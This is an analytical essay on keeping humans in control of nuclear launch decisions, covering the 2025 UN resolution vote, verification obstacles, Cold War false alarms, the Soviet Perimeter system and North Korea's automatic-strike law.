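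The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. So none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, though seven say they accept human control.

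Their reasons, as summarised by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, had little to do with automated launch. Russia thought it was too early for the Assembly to take up the matter because the nuclear powers had not yet discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said the resolution did not cover risks beyond command systems or account for differences in how the nuclear-armed states run those systems and disclose information about them.

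The Western objection is accurate in that the resolution mentions possible benefits of AI for disarmament, such as better verification, but none for warning or command. But the resolution does not forbid AI in either, and it expressly allows command systems that contain AI, provided that humans control them. The joint text of 2022 already covered everything critical to informing and executing a decision, so the resolution would have added little to what the three Western powers had already promised.

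Governments that voted for the resolution would have found it harder to refuse when others asked what their policies meant in practice. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against being expected to explain themselves. They may also have disliked the text's repeated references to eliminating nuclear weapons. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. France and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained, so they objected to something in the nuclear text, not to UN discussion of military AI as such. The United States voted against both resolutions, so its opposition was more general.

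If governments will not vote for a non-binding version of their own promises, they are unlikely to accept a binding treaty soon. But the resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026, so its supporters can try for a text that more of the nuclear powers could accept.

### Why an inspector could not settle the matter

Arms control inspectors have had the most success with things that are large, few and slow to build. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, in which its officers could visit a base and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Cheating on a large scale would have taken years of construction that satellites could see.

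Suppose a treaty gave foreign inspectors one surprise visit a year to a national command centre, with permission to read the launch software. They would first need to know that the code on the screen was the code in use. They could partly solve this problem by recording the program's digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program, and comparing it on their next visit. But a state might not need to alter the program. Inspectors who found Lowther and McGiffin's system in manual mode would have no violation to report. If the state used automatic mode only during one two-week crisis a year, a visit on a random day would have about a 4 percent chance of catching it. In practice the chance would be close to zero, because no government would let inspectors in during a crisis.

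The inspectors would also have to rule out a second system, which would mean examining every route by which an order could reach a missile crew. The most important fact about the people in the chain is whether the officer who confirms a launch really judges each case or has instructions to confirm whatever the screen shows. Inspectors could not observe this even after examining every route, and the written procedures might be identical in both cases.

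A government has good reasons to refuse such a visit even if it has nothing to hide. If inspectors learned which links carry the launch order and what crews do when a link fails, the inspectors' military would know what to attack first. If they learned which sensor readings count as confirmation of an attack, that military could try to fake or suppress those readings.

Little official work on the problem seems to be under way. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the mandate of a new UN group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, who will meet between January 2027 and September 2029. Their suggested topics include warheads, nuclear material, facilities and delivery systems, but not software or launch procedures. The omission is reasonable for a group concerned with disarmament, but it means the experts best placed to study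 the problem have not been asked to do so.

Cheating on a promise of human control would, however, usually bring less benefit than cheating on a missile limit, because hidden missiles are still useful in a war, while a hidden automated launch system deters nobody. If a government automates in order to make a threat, other states don't need inspections to detect the violation, because the government has to announce it. This is a strong argument for the ban that Schwartz and Horowitz want. Under a ban, other states could respond at once with sanctions they had agreed in advance. Bluffing would also do a leader more harm, since it would mean claiming to have broken the law. A ban could therefore work fairly well without verification against governments that automate to make threats. It would do much less against a frightened government that kept its system secret.

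### What states could offer instead

States that will not admit inspectors can still give one another some evidence. How much it is worth depends on whether a cheat would find it harder to provide than an honest state would. In terms of odds,

*new odds of cheating = old odds × (chance a cheat would do this ÷ chance an honest state would)*.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that its rival has secretly automated its launch decisions. The rival declares that humans will always decide. If a cheat and an honest state are equally likely to say so, the declaration should not change the government's estimate. Now suppose the rival publishes its launch procedure in some detail and lets its legislature question the officers who run it. If an honest state would do this 60 percent of the time and a cheat only 20 percent, the odds fall to 1 to 27, or a little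 under 4 percent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why lengthening a declaration adds little reassurance, while exposing more people to awkward questions can add more.

A government can publish its procedures without revealing anything an enemy could use. It could state that its law forbids any launch order unless a person has decided on it since the attack began, and that its software has no mode that can send an order without that decision. It could name the office responsible for checking this without describing the software. The General Assembly asked for something similar in resolution 80/23, and left each state free to withhold whatever would harm its security. Pakistan's complaint about different habits of disclosure is fair, though. A small arsenal may depend on secrecy for its survival, so its owner has more to lose from publishing details than the United States does.

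The independent fail-safe reviews proposed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative could serve the same purpose. A state would keep the findings secret but could disclose that a review had taken place, who carried it out and which questions it covered. Two rivals might go further and agree on a common list of questions. These could include whether any order can reach a crew without a human decision, what the software does when it loses contact with the leadership, and how often officers in exercises reject a false warning that the software has classified as real. Neither side would learn the other's answers, but each would know that the other had needed to look for them. The reviews would be worth doing for safety reasons even if nobody abroad believed the disclosures.

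American and Chinese officers could address the undefined terms at little risk by discussing hypothetical cases, such as a response that a president selects in peacetime, a countdown that an officer can stop, or a confirmation that takes ten seconds. They would say whether each one counts as human control, without revealing whether their own systems work that way. If they disagreed, they would learn before a crisis that the two governments understood the same promise differently. The two countries' new AI dialogue is an obvious place for this, if both governments are willing to include nuclear weapons.

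The planned channel for AI incidents and the memorandum on military crisis communication could help with accidents that have already begun. A government whose software had issued a false alarm, or whose drone had strayed, could explain what had happened before the other side reacted. The explanation might be a lie, so the receiving government would need time to check it against its own sensor data. Officials could agree in advance on what counts as an incident and who must answer the call.

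The simplest improvement would be to write the Shenzhen understanding down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish a joint text that names nuclear weapons, repeats the promise of 2024 and requires a person to make the launch decision after an attack has begun. The text would not be verifiable or legally binding, but its wording would exclude a system that acts on choices made in peacetime, which could otherwise be allowed.

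## Would an automated launch system endanger the state that owns it?

A government has a selfish reason to keep humans in command only if an automated system would seriously endanger its owner. Scharre calls harm to the owner blowback. As far as outsiders know, no country has left launch decisions to a machine long enough to learn how often it would fail. The best substitute for that experience is the record of false alarms that people caught, because each one gives some idea of what a machine would have done with the same warning.

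### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A test scenario had got into the live display at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, and the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. But other command posts also received data directly from satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. Officers noticed the mismatch within about a minute and judged the attack false in less than six. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes. At least ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board.

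The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD's 1979 false alarm occurred when test software moved into the live display for unknown reasons. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Most accounts instead blame a training tape loaded by mistake.

The false alarms of 1980 came from a test message that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. It had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. Early on 3 June, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate's armed services committee, reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, and eighteen seconds later many more.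 The command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, adds that the Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Officers doubted the warnings because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers followed no pattern and differed between command posts. It still took them more than half an hour to end the alert. NORAD then installed a software fix, which failed on 6 June when the same fault put 2,000 missiles on the screen. Bomber crews started their engines again. Brown called the situation "very serious".

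One of these alarms may have come within a minute of reaching Carter. According to a memoir by the former defence secretary Robert Gates, which the National Security Archive quotes, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then a second call reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before he meant to ring Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

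The date of the story is uncertain. The Archive places it in November 1979, but Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, says the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, when the alarm did start at about 2:26 a.m. But Gates mentions exercise tapes, which fit only the 1979 alarm.

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. People had evaluated the data at every step, and the officers had never called a "missile attack conference", the final stage, which brings in the president. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less comfortable, pointing out that the alarms might have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. This could easily have happened. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, the Soviet navy fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands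 in a training exercise, and the apparent path of one was odd enough for senior American officers to join a conference. If the chip had failed that morning, the sensors would have detected real launches during the false alarm.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, concluded that reflected sunlight probably caused the false alarm and that the satellites' viewing angle contributed to it. To prevent false alarms, Soviet designers had made the satellites view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn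 equinox the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor.

Petrov thought that a real American attack would be massive and that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov had put the odds of a real attack at about 50% before he reported a malfunction. Thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov said that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it".

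According to the BBC's account, Soviet protocol was to retaliate, so Petrov may have saved the world. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, doubts this. He writes on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its soil before launching anything. The computer automatically sent such alarms up the chain of command, and at least three levels above Petrov would have assessed this one. At most, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate. Podvig still thinks Petrov's decision was brave and correct, especially because the satellites' designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals.

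The last of the well-known alarms came on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. The rocket looked to them like an American submarine missile that might explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. They worked out within minutes that it was no threat. The next day Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said the alarm had made him turn to his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

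Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of the launch. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig rates it "3 out of 10". He thinks it very unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. Russia's army was doing badly in Chechnya at the time, so a reminder of the country's nuclear weapons was useful.

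Petrov's reasoning would not have worked in every case. In 1979 the screens showed the kind of massive attack he was expecting, and in 1995 the Russian military had a particular reason to fear a single missile. A programmer who studied only Petrov's alarm might have written a rule to ignore small attacks. That rule would have dismissed the 1995 rocket, but not the hundreds of missiles on the screens in 1979 and 1980. It would also have ignored a real attack by the single blinding missile that the Russians feared.

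### What a machine would have done

The sceptics are probably right that none of these alarms came very close to a launch. But their main reason is that so many people and procedures stood between the warning and the weapons, and automated launch would remove some of them. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* describes the past danger as greater and credits individuals, who often disobeyed protocol, with preventing a launch. Both views suggest that human involvement is valuable.

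Disobedience could be mild. In October 1979 an American radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land in the sea off Oregon. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that under the procedures the duty officer should have started a call that included the defence secretary. The officers considered it and held off, whereas a program following the same procedures would have placed the call.

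Podvig's other reason for scepticism is that Soviet forces would have waited for explosions. This gives less support to human command, because a designer could program a machine to wait too. The danger therefore depends heavily on what triggers the launch. The table applies three possible triggers to the four alarms, with results inferred from what the sensors detected at the time.

| False alarm | Launches on any warning of attack | Launches only if satellites and radars both detect an attack | Launches only after nuclear explosions at home and loss of contact with leaders |
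|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, test software | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| 1980, faulty chip | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| 1983, sunlight on clouds | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| 1995, research rocket | Possible launch | Probably no launch | No launch |

The first system would have been a disaster for its owner. The second would have done well, but because it waits for the radars, it loses the extra time the Soviet Union gained by building satellites to extend its warning from about 15 minutes to 30. It might also miss an attack from submarines, because the Russian satellites of 1995 watched the missile fields in the United States. If the designers had made an exception for submarine missiles, the Norwegian rocket could have met the system's conditions for launch.

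The third system would have ignored all four alarms. An accidental launch would be more likely in wartime. If a limited nuclear strike damaged the capital's communications, the system might launch everything while the leaders were still alive and trying to stop the war.

### Why most attack warnings would be false

In the eighteen months to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections turned out to be an attack. Because attacks are so rare, any single warning is less likely to be real, even if it comes from a very accurate system.

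Suppose, purely for illustration, that one alarm in 10,000 is a real attack. The system recognises 99 percent of real attacks and mistakes only 0.1 percent of false alarms for attacks. Out of a million alarms, 100 are real, and the system identifies 99 of them. It also misreads about 1,000 of the 999,900 false ones. The share of its "attack" verdicts that are right is

*99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9 percent*.

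If this system could launch on its own, it would start about ten wars by mistake for every real attack it answered.

Even one real attack per 10,000 alarms may be too high an estimate, since at about 100 serious alarms a year it would mean one attack a century. If the yearly chance of attack is 0.04 percent, the figure used earlier, fewer than one in 200 of the system's reports of an attack would be right. Whatever the chance of attack, the system would mistake a false alarm for a real attack about once every ten years. The earlier comparison of accidents and deterrence assumed that automation would add only 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk of accidental war. To keep the added risk that low, the system could misread no more than one alarm in 200,000.

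A second sensor can make warnings much more reliable. Suppose that the launch system needs two warnings, each as accurate as before, and that their errors are independent. Both would then misread the same false alarm only once in a million times, and about 99 percent of the joint warnings would be right. But if one in ten of the first sensor's errors also affects the second, only about half would be right. Errors can have a common cause if one program processes both sets of data, or if one hacker gets into both. The safety of an automated system would therefore depend more on the independence of its sensors than on the accuracy of each one.

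### Why testing cannot settle it

If a system has a chance *p* of failing in each trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, engineers need enough successful trials that a worse system would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

*0.9999ⁿ < 0.05*, which gives *n* ≈ 30,000.

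A single failure along the way raises the number to about 47,000, and any major change to the software means starting again.

A computer could run 30,000 simulated alarms quickly, but only the alarms that somebody had thought of. Soviet engineers believed they had dealt with stray sunlight, so a simulation based on their assumptions would probably have shown that the satellites worked. Testing can also cause false alarms. Test software produced the alarm of 1979, and the alarm of 6 June 1980 came while NORAD was trying to reproduce a fault from three days before.

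Real alarms make better tests. At the rates of 1979 and 1980, the United States would need about 12 years to collect 30,000 alarms of all kinds, most of which would be easy cases, and about 300 years to collect 30,000 serious ones.

Real alarms also test only whether the system recognises a false alarm, because there has been no surprise nuclear attack to learn from. Engineers would have to guess the signs of one, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a Soviet computer system called VRYAN was meant to predict an American attack from clues such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so they sent in worthless information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that past safety reviews assumed engineers could adequately test the technology in nuclear systems, an assumption that may no longer hold with AI.

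### Deliberate false alarms

An error rate measured on accidents is a poor guide to how a system will handle deception, because an attacker will look for the one pattern in a thousand that fools it. AI Frontiers notes that making AI resistant to manipulated data has historically been very hard. Hart and Goldwater already worried that stray data might distract the people on duty just before a real attack.

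A third country or a terrorist group might want to cause a launch rather than prevent one. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) revives the Cold War term "catalytic nuclear war" for a nuclear war between two states that an outsider provokes. Breaking into early-warning satellites and radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but Johnson expects AI to make it easier. A September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic, cited by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, found that governments and other groups had tried to use advanced AI for cyber, influence and military-related activities.

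Johnson gives an example from 2016 that involved no hacking. A website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was untrue. The minister was fooled as easily as a machine might have been, but he responded with a tweet, which left time for a correction.

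Automated launch would give outsiders more to gain from faking signs of an attack. To use the system as a threat, its owner would have to announce it and what triggers it, which would also tell outsiders which signals to fake. A system that waits for both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leaders is much harder to fool, though a terrorist with one real bomb and good hackers might manage it.

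### When two systems react to each other

An automated launch system that never misread its own sensors could still start a war by reacting to another country's response to a false alarm. During American false alarms, planes took off and engines started, and these precautions were visible from outside. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might notice an American alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

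During the Able Archer exercise in November 1983, NATO forces loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft, and the Soviet Union responded by preparing real ones, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. American intelligence noticed, but Leonard Perroots, an Air Force general, recommended that the United States not respond in kind.

An alert dies out if each side answers the other's precautions with steps 80 percent as large, but it grows every round if the steps are 120 percent as large. Perroots stopped the exchange by not responding. Two automated systems could go through many rounds before anyone in his position had read the first report. Neither country could know in advance whether the reactions would grow, because that depends on both programs and each country knows only its own. For the same reason, AI Frontiers expects opposing military AIs to interact for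 the first time in a live crisis.

### Could a machine reason as Petrov did?

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a modern language model might have done as well as Petrov because, unlike the Soviet program, it would have information about how nuclear attacks are likely to unfold and the consequences of a mistake. Scharre replied, "They might, maybe", but asked how reliably they would do so. Brookings argues that AI trained on Cold War doctrine might have chosen war in 1962 and 1983, but concedes that very good AI might show more restraint than some people would.

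Rodriguez is probably right about what the models can do. The best models of late 2026 may well be able to work out that five missiles would be a strange first strike. Given the satellite's position and the weather over Montana, one of them might have identified clouds as a possible cause of the alarm within seconds, while Petrov had to rely partly on a feeling. Fatigue and fear of superiors would not have affected its assessment either.

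The people in these incidents also made mistakes. In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), Podvig reconstructed the 1980 alarms and concluded that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Officers had sensor data showing no attack, but they kept following their checklists. On 6 June, Strategic Air Command already knew about the fault but again ordered its crews to start their engines. It kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference. In 1962, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on Cuba, where the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons.

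The human record does not prove much statistically either. If the United States had faced 100 serious alarms a year for fifty years, 5,000 alarms without a mistaken launch would show with 95 percent confidence only that people launch by mistake less than once in about 1,700 alarms. That would not be enough to establish a rate below one in 10,000. The human record is still better evidence than exists for any machine, because it comes from real alarms and from people who knew they might be about to die.

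Asking a model about Petrov's alarm would prove little, because its training data almost certainly include the story and the right answer. A fair test needs unpublished false alarms, mixed with simulated attacks so the model cannot score well by always answering "false alarm". It must also repeat each case many times, since the models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their advice when asked the same question again. Consistency alone would not be enough, because identical copies of a model at four command posts would tend to make the same mistake. In 1980, officers at four posts compared their screens and found the numbers did not match.

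Even if a machine had better judgement than Petrov, that would not be a good reason to remove the human. If a launch requires both the machine and a person to agree, the person can only block launches. He might prevent retaliation for a real attack, either by refusing or because he is already dead, but he would not make a mistaken launch more likely unless his presence made the designers careless. A model that reasons as well as Petrov would therefore be most useful in Petrov's job, where it could stop a launch but not start one.

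### What evidence would justify trust

A government could test how dangerous its automated launch system was by running it for years alongside its human crews, without connecting it to any weapons. The system would record a verdict on each alarm before the crews reached theirs. People who had not built it would invent new false alarms to test it, and hackers with full access to the software would try to trigger a launch. The engineers would have to leave the software unchanged throughout, which would be hard to accept while AI improves every few months.

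If the system did much better than the crews, that would be evidence that it could recognise false alarms, and would weaken the self-interest argument. The result would be a less reliable guide to how the system would perform in a crisis, when enemies are moving forces, jamming sensors and perhaps running automated systems of their own. A false alarm that appeared on satellites and radars at once would strengthen the self-interest argument, because the safest way to launch on warning depends on the two not failing together.

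For now, a system that launches on warning alone looks dangerous enough to its owner to deter a sensible government from adopting it. The case is weaker against a system that launches only after it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leaders, since it would not have launched during any of the false alarms described here. A government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might accept the remaining risk.

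## What states that feared a strike on their leaders have built

The Soviet Union automated almost every step of a retaliatory launch but left one step to a few officers in a bunker. North Korea went further on paper in 2022, when it passed a law providing for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its command system. Both governments thought a war might begin with an attempt to kill their leaders, so they had more reason than most to let a machine order the launch.

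### How Perimeter worked

In the 1970s Soviet planners feared that a sudden American attack would leave them with thousands of warheads and nobody to order their use. The fear grew in the early 1980s, as the United States prepared to station fast, accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviet Union responded by building Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand". It entered service in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

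Nearly everything outsiders know about Perimeter comes from people who worked on it. Blair (1993) published the first details in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key points. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had spent his career on Soviet nuclear command, later talked to the American journalists David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson. Hoffman used the interviews in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), and Thompson used them in a 2009 article for *Wired*.

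On 13 November 1984, by Blair's account, the Soviet military rehearsed what would happen after its leaders were dead. American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, had sent a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. The station could then order a launch on its own.

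The station then sent a launch order to a communications rocket at a test site in southern Russia. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. In a real war, several of these rockets would have spent half an hour crossing the Soviet missile fields and transmitting the order to fire. The missiles would have launched even if their crews were dead, and an enemy could not have stopped the order by cutting cables on the ground.

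Perimeter was normally switched off. Blair expected the General Staff to activate it in a nuclear crisis by sending the partial codes. Smith (2009), in a blog post that shares the title *The Dead Hand* with Hoffman's book, says it would be activated later, once the leadership had detected possible incoming missiles. On Smith's account, the system would have been on for minutes at a time, rather than the weeks that Blair's account allows.

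Once Perimeter was on, its sensors checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Beudot lists sensors for ground tremors, light and air pressure. None of these detects missiles in flight, so sunlight on clouds could not have set them off. Combining them also rules out most natural events, since an earthquake shakes the ground without a flash. But the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 produced a brilliant flash, a blast wave and a small tremor. If Perimeter had been on that morning, it might have needed another test to distinguish the meteor from a nuclear explosion.

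According to Thompson, Perimeter tested whether the General Staff could still be in command by checking for working communication links to its war room. If it found them, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack, it shut down, because someone was presumably still alive to decide. If the links were down, launch authority passed directly to whoever was on duty in Perimeter's own bunker, however junior.

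### The officers who held the last decision

Yarynich visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. They were concrete spheres deep underground, where a handful of duty officers "might someday make a doomsday decision" (West Hawaii Today, 2012). Beudot says there were three officers.

Specialists disagree about how much choice the officers had. In 1993 Blair wrote that a "small team" carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automatic. Yarynich said the officers would make a choice, and told Hoffman that one of them might refuse, since it made no sense to destroy the second half of the world because the first half was gone. RAND, an American research organisation, examined how a false signal from the Dead Hand could start a war and described it as allowing a launch without oversight from national leaders, which would be true whether or not the officers had a real choice.

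Blair and Yarynich may have been describing the same equipment. Nothing would happen unless somebody pressed a button. Whether pressing it was a decision depended on the officers' orders, which nobody has published. If their orders were to fire whenever the lights showed explosions and lost contact, they would only have had to obey. They could still have disobeyed, which a computer could not, but they would have had little information besides the lights because they had lost contact with the people they might have telephoned.

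There is some evidence that the Soviet Union considered removing the officers from the system. In the early 1990s John Hines, an American researcher under a Pentagon contract, interviewed former Soviet officials and weapons designers. One of them, Viktor Surikov, said his team had designed a version in which the sensors would launch the command rockets with no human involved. He said that Oleg Baklanov, a senior Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry, approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. Hoffman also concluded that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system and decided against it.

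Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, however, described to Hines a system that sounded fully automatic once someone had switched it on. He may have left out the duty officers because he thought they had no real choice, or he may have been describing the rejected design. The evidence for the rejection is good but not conclusive, because it rests on a few men's memories of secret work. If Surikov was right, the objection came from the soldier most responsible for making sure that the Soviet Union could retaliate, and he made it without pressure from a treaty or public opinion.

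### Why Moscow hid it

Yarynich called keeping Perimeter secret "utter stupidity", because a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows about it. The secrecy makes more sense if the system was mainly for the Soviet leaders' own benefit.

WarfareSims' blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson's finding that Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, another Russian specialist, both said Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who saw an attack warning could wait to find out if it was true, because Perimeter would retaliate if it was. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". In the opening of Thompson's article, reproduced in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, Yarynich calls the system "very, very nice" because it takes "unique responsibility" away from politicians and the military.

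A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a leader thinks that the warning is real with probability *p*, and that his forces will still retaliate with probability *q* if he waits and the attack is real. Suppose he also considers failing to retaliate exactly as bad as starting a war by mistake. He should launch on warning only if

*p × (1 − q) > 1 − p*, which is the same as *p > 1 / (2 − q)*.

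If waiting means certain defeat without retaliation, *q* is 0 and he should launch once he thinks the warning is more likely real than not. If Perimeter raises *q* to 90 percent, he should wait unless he is at least 91 percent sure the warning is real. In 1983, Petrov put the odds at about even, far below that threshold.

In the same formula, officers who might refuse to fire reduce *q*, so a fully automatic system would have reassured the leaders more than Perimeter did. Akhromeyev gave up that extra reassurance, apparently because he thought it wasn't worth removing the last people who could stop a mistake.

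Secrecy is only moderate evidence for this account of Perimeter's purpose. The Soviet Union hid most things about its nuclear forces, and an enemy who knew about the radio station would have tried to destroy it first. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov were also describing a Soviet achievement in very favorable terms. But if Moscow had wanted mainly to frighten Washington, it could have leaked the system's existence without revealing its locations, and it apparently never tried. The calming effect could also be dangerous, because a leader who feels sure of retaliation may take more risks earlier in a crisis, before there is any warning to wait out.

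### Perimeter today

Russia seems to have kept Perimeter. In 1993 Blair reported that it was still on combat alert and that Moscow was spending heavily to modernise it. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. In 2020 Vladimir Putin spoke of a hardened nuclear command post and told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced" they already were (The Moscow Times, 2020). Nobody outside Russia can say whether the upgrades left the duty officers in place.

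Russians now talk about Perimeter much more freely. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand" during an argument on social media, and Trump announced the next day that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Perhaps Medvedev was only being rude, but a system that Soviet leaders apparently built to calm themselves had become a way to threaten an enemy. That would make it easier for a Russian government to bluff about automation if it wanted to.

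Russia also needs Perimeter more than it did a few years ago. According to Podvig's blog, *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, the country seemed to have only three early-warning satellites left in March 2025, and by that December the space part of the system was "not in good shape". Without satellites, Russian leaders would have to rely on radars, which detect missiles later. Perimeter lets them accept that delay because it waits for explosions anyway. If they also stopped trusting Perimeter, they might feel they had to fire on the first radar signal.

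### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea's law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that this provision was new and interprets it as a warning that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear strike. American and South Korean forces had rehearsed an attack to kill him.

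"Automatically" could refer to a machine or to people with orders to fire without waiting for new ones. Standing orders are much more likely. The same law creates a command organisation, with members chosen by Kim, to assist him from the decision to its execution. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), from the North Korea website 38 North, argues that this suggests humans in the loop, who would probably have an order prepared in advance to launch whatever weapons are available at targets already assigned. In a Reuters analysis published by The Business Standard as *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the nuclear specialist Ankit Panda also considered a machine unlikely and thought Kim was more likely to leave the task to a designated official.

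A machine would also need sensors that could tell an attack on the leadership from a power cut. North Korea's law mentions no such sensors, and the country has no known early-warning satellites.

Standing orders can have some of the same faults as an automated system. According to 38 North, Kim probably does not want surviving officials to reconsider the plan. If that is right, they would carry out a choice he had made earlier, much as Lowther and McGiffin's software would carry out a president's, and could stop it only by disobeying.

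The law's trigger is also far looser than Perimeter's. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, but in North Korea an attack that puts the command system "in danger" is enough, even if it is conventional. The United States hit roughly 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war (Bennett, 2026, *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*). A similar attack on North Korea would probably meet the law's condition within an hour. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the automatic clause greatly increases the risk of a nuclear strike by accident or miscalculation.

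In May 2026 many news outlets reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require a nuclear strike if an enemy assassinated Kim. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* (2026) linked the change to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. The reports seem to have confused the constitution with a 2022 law. The "updated" provision that Fox News quoted is almost word for word the same as that law, which predates Khamenei's killing and so cannot be a response to it.

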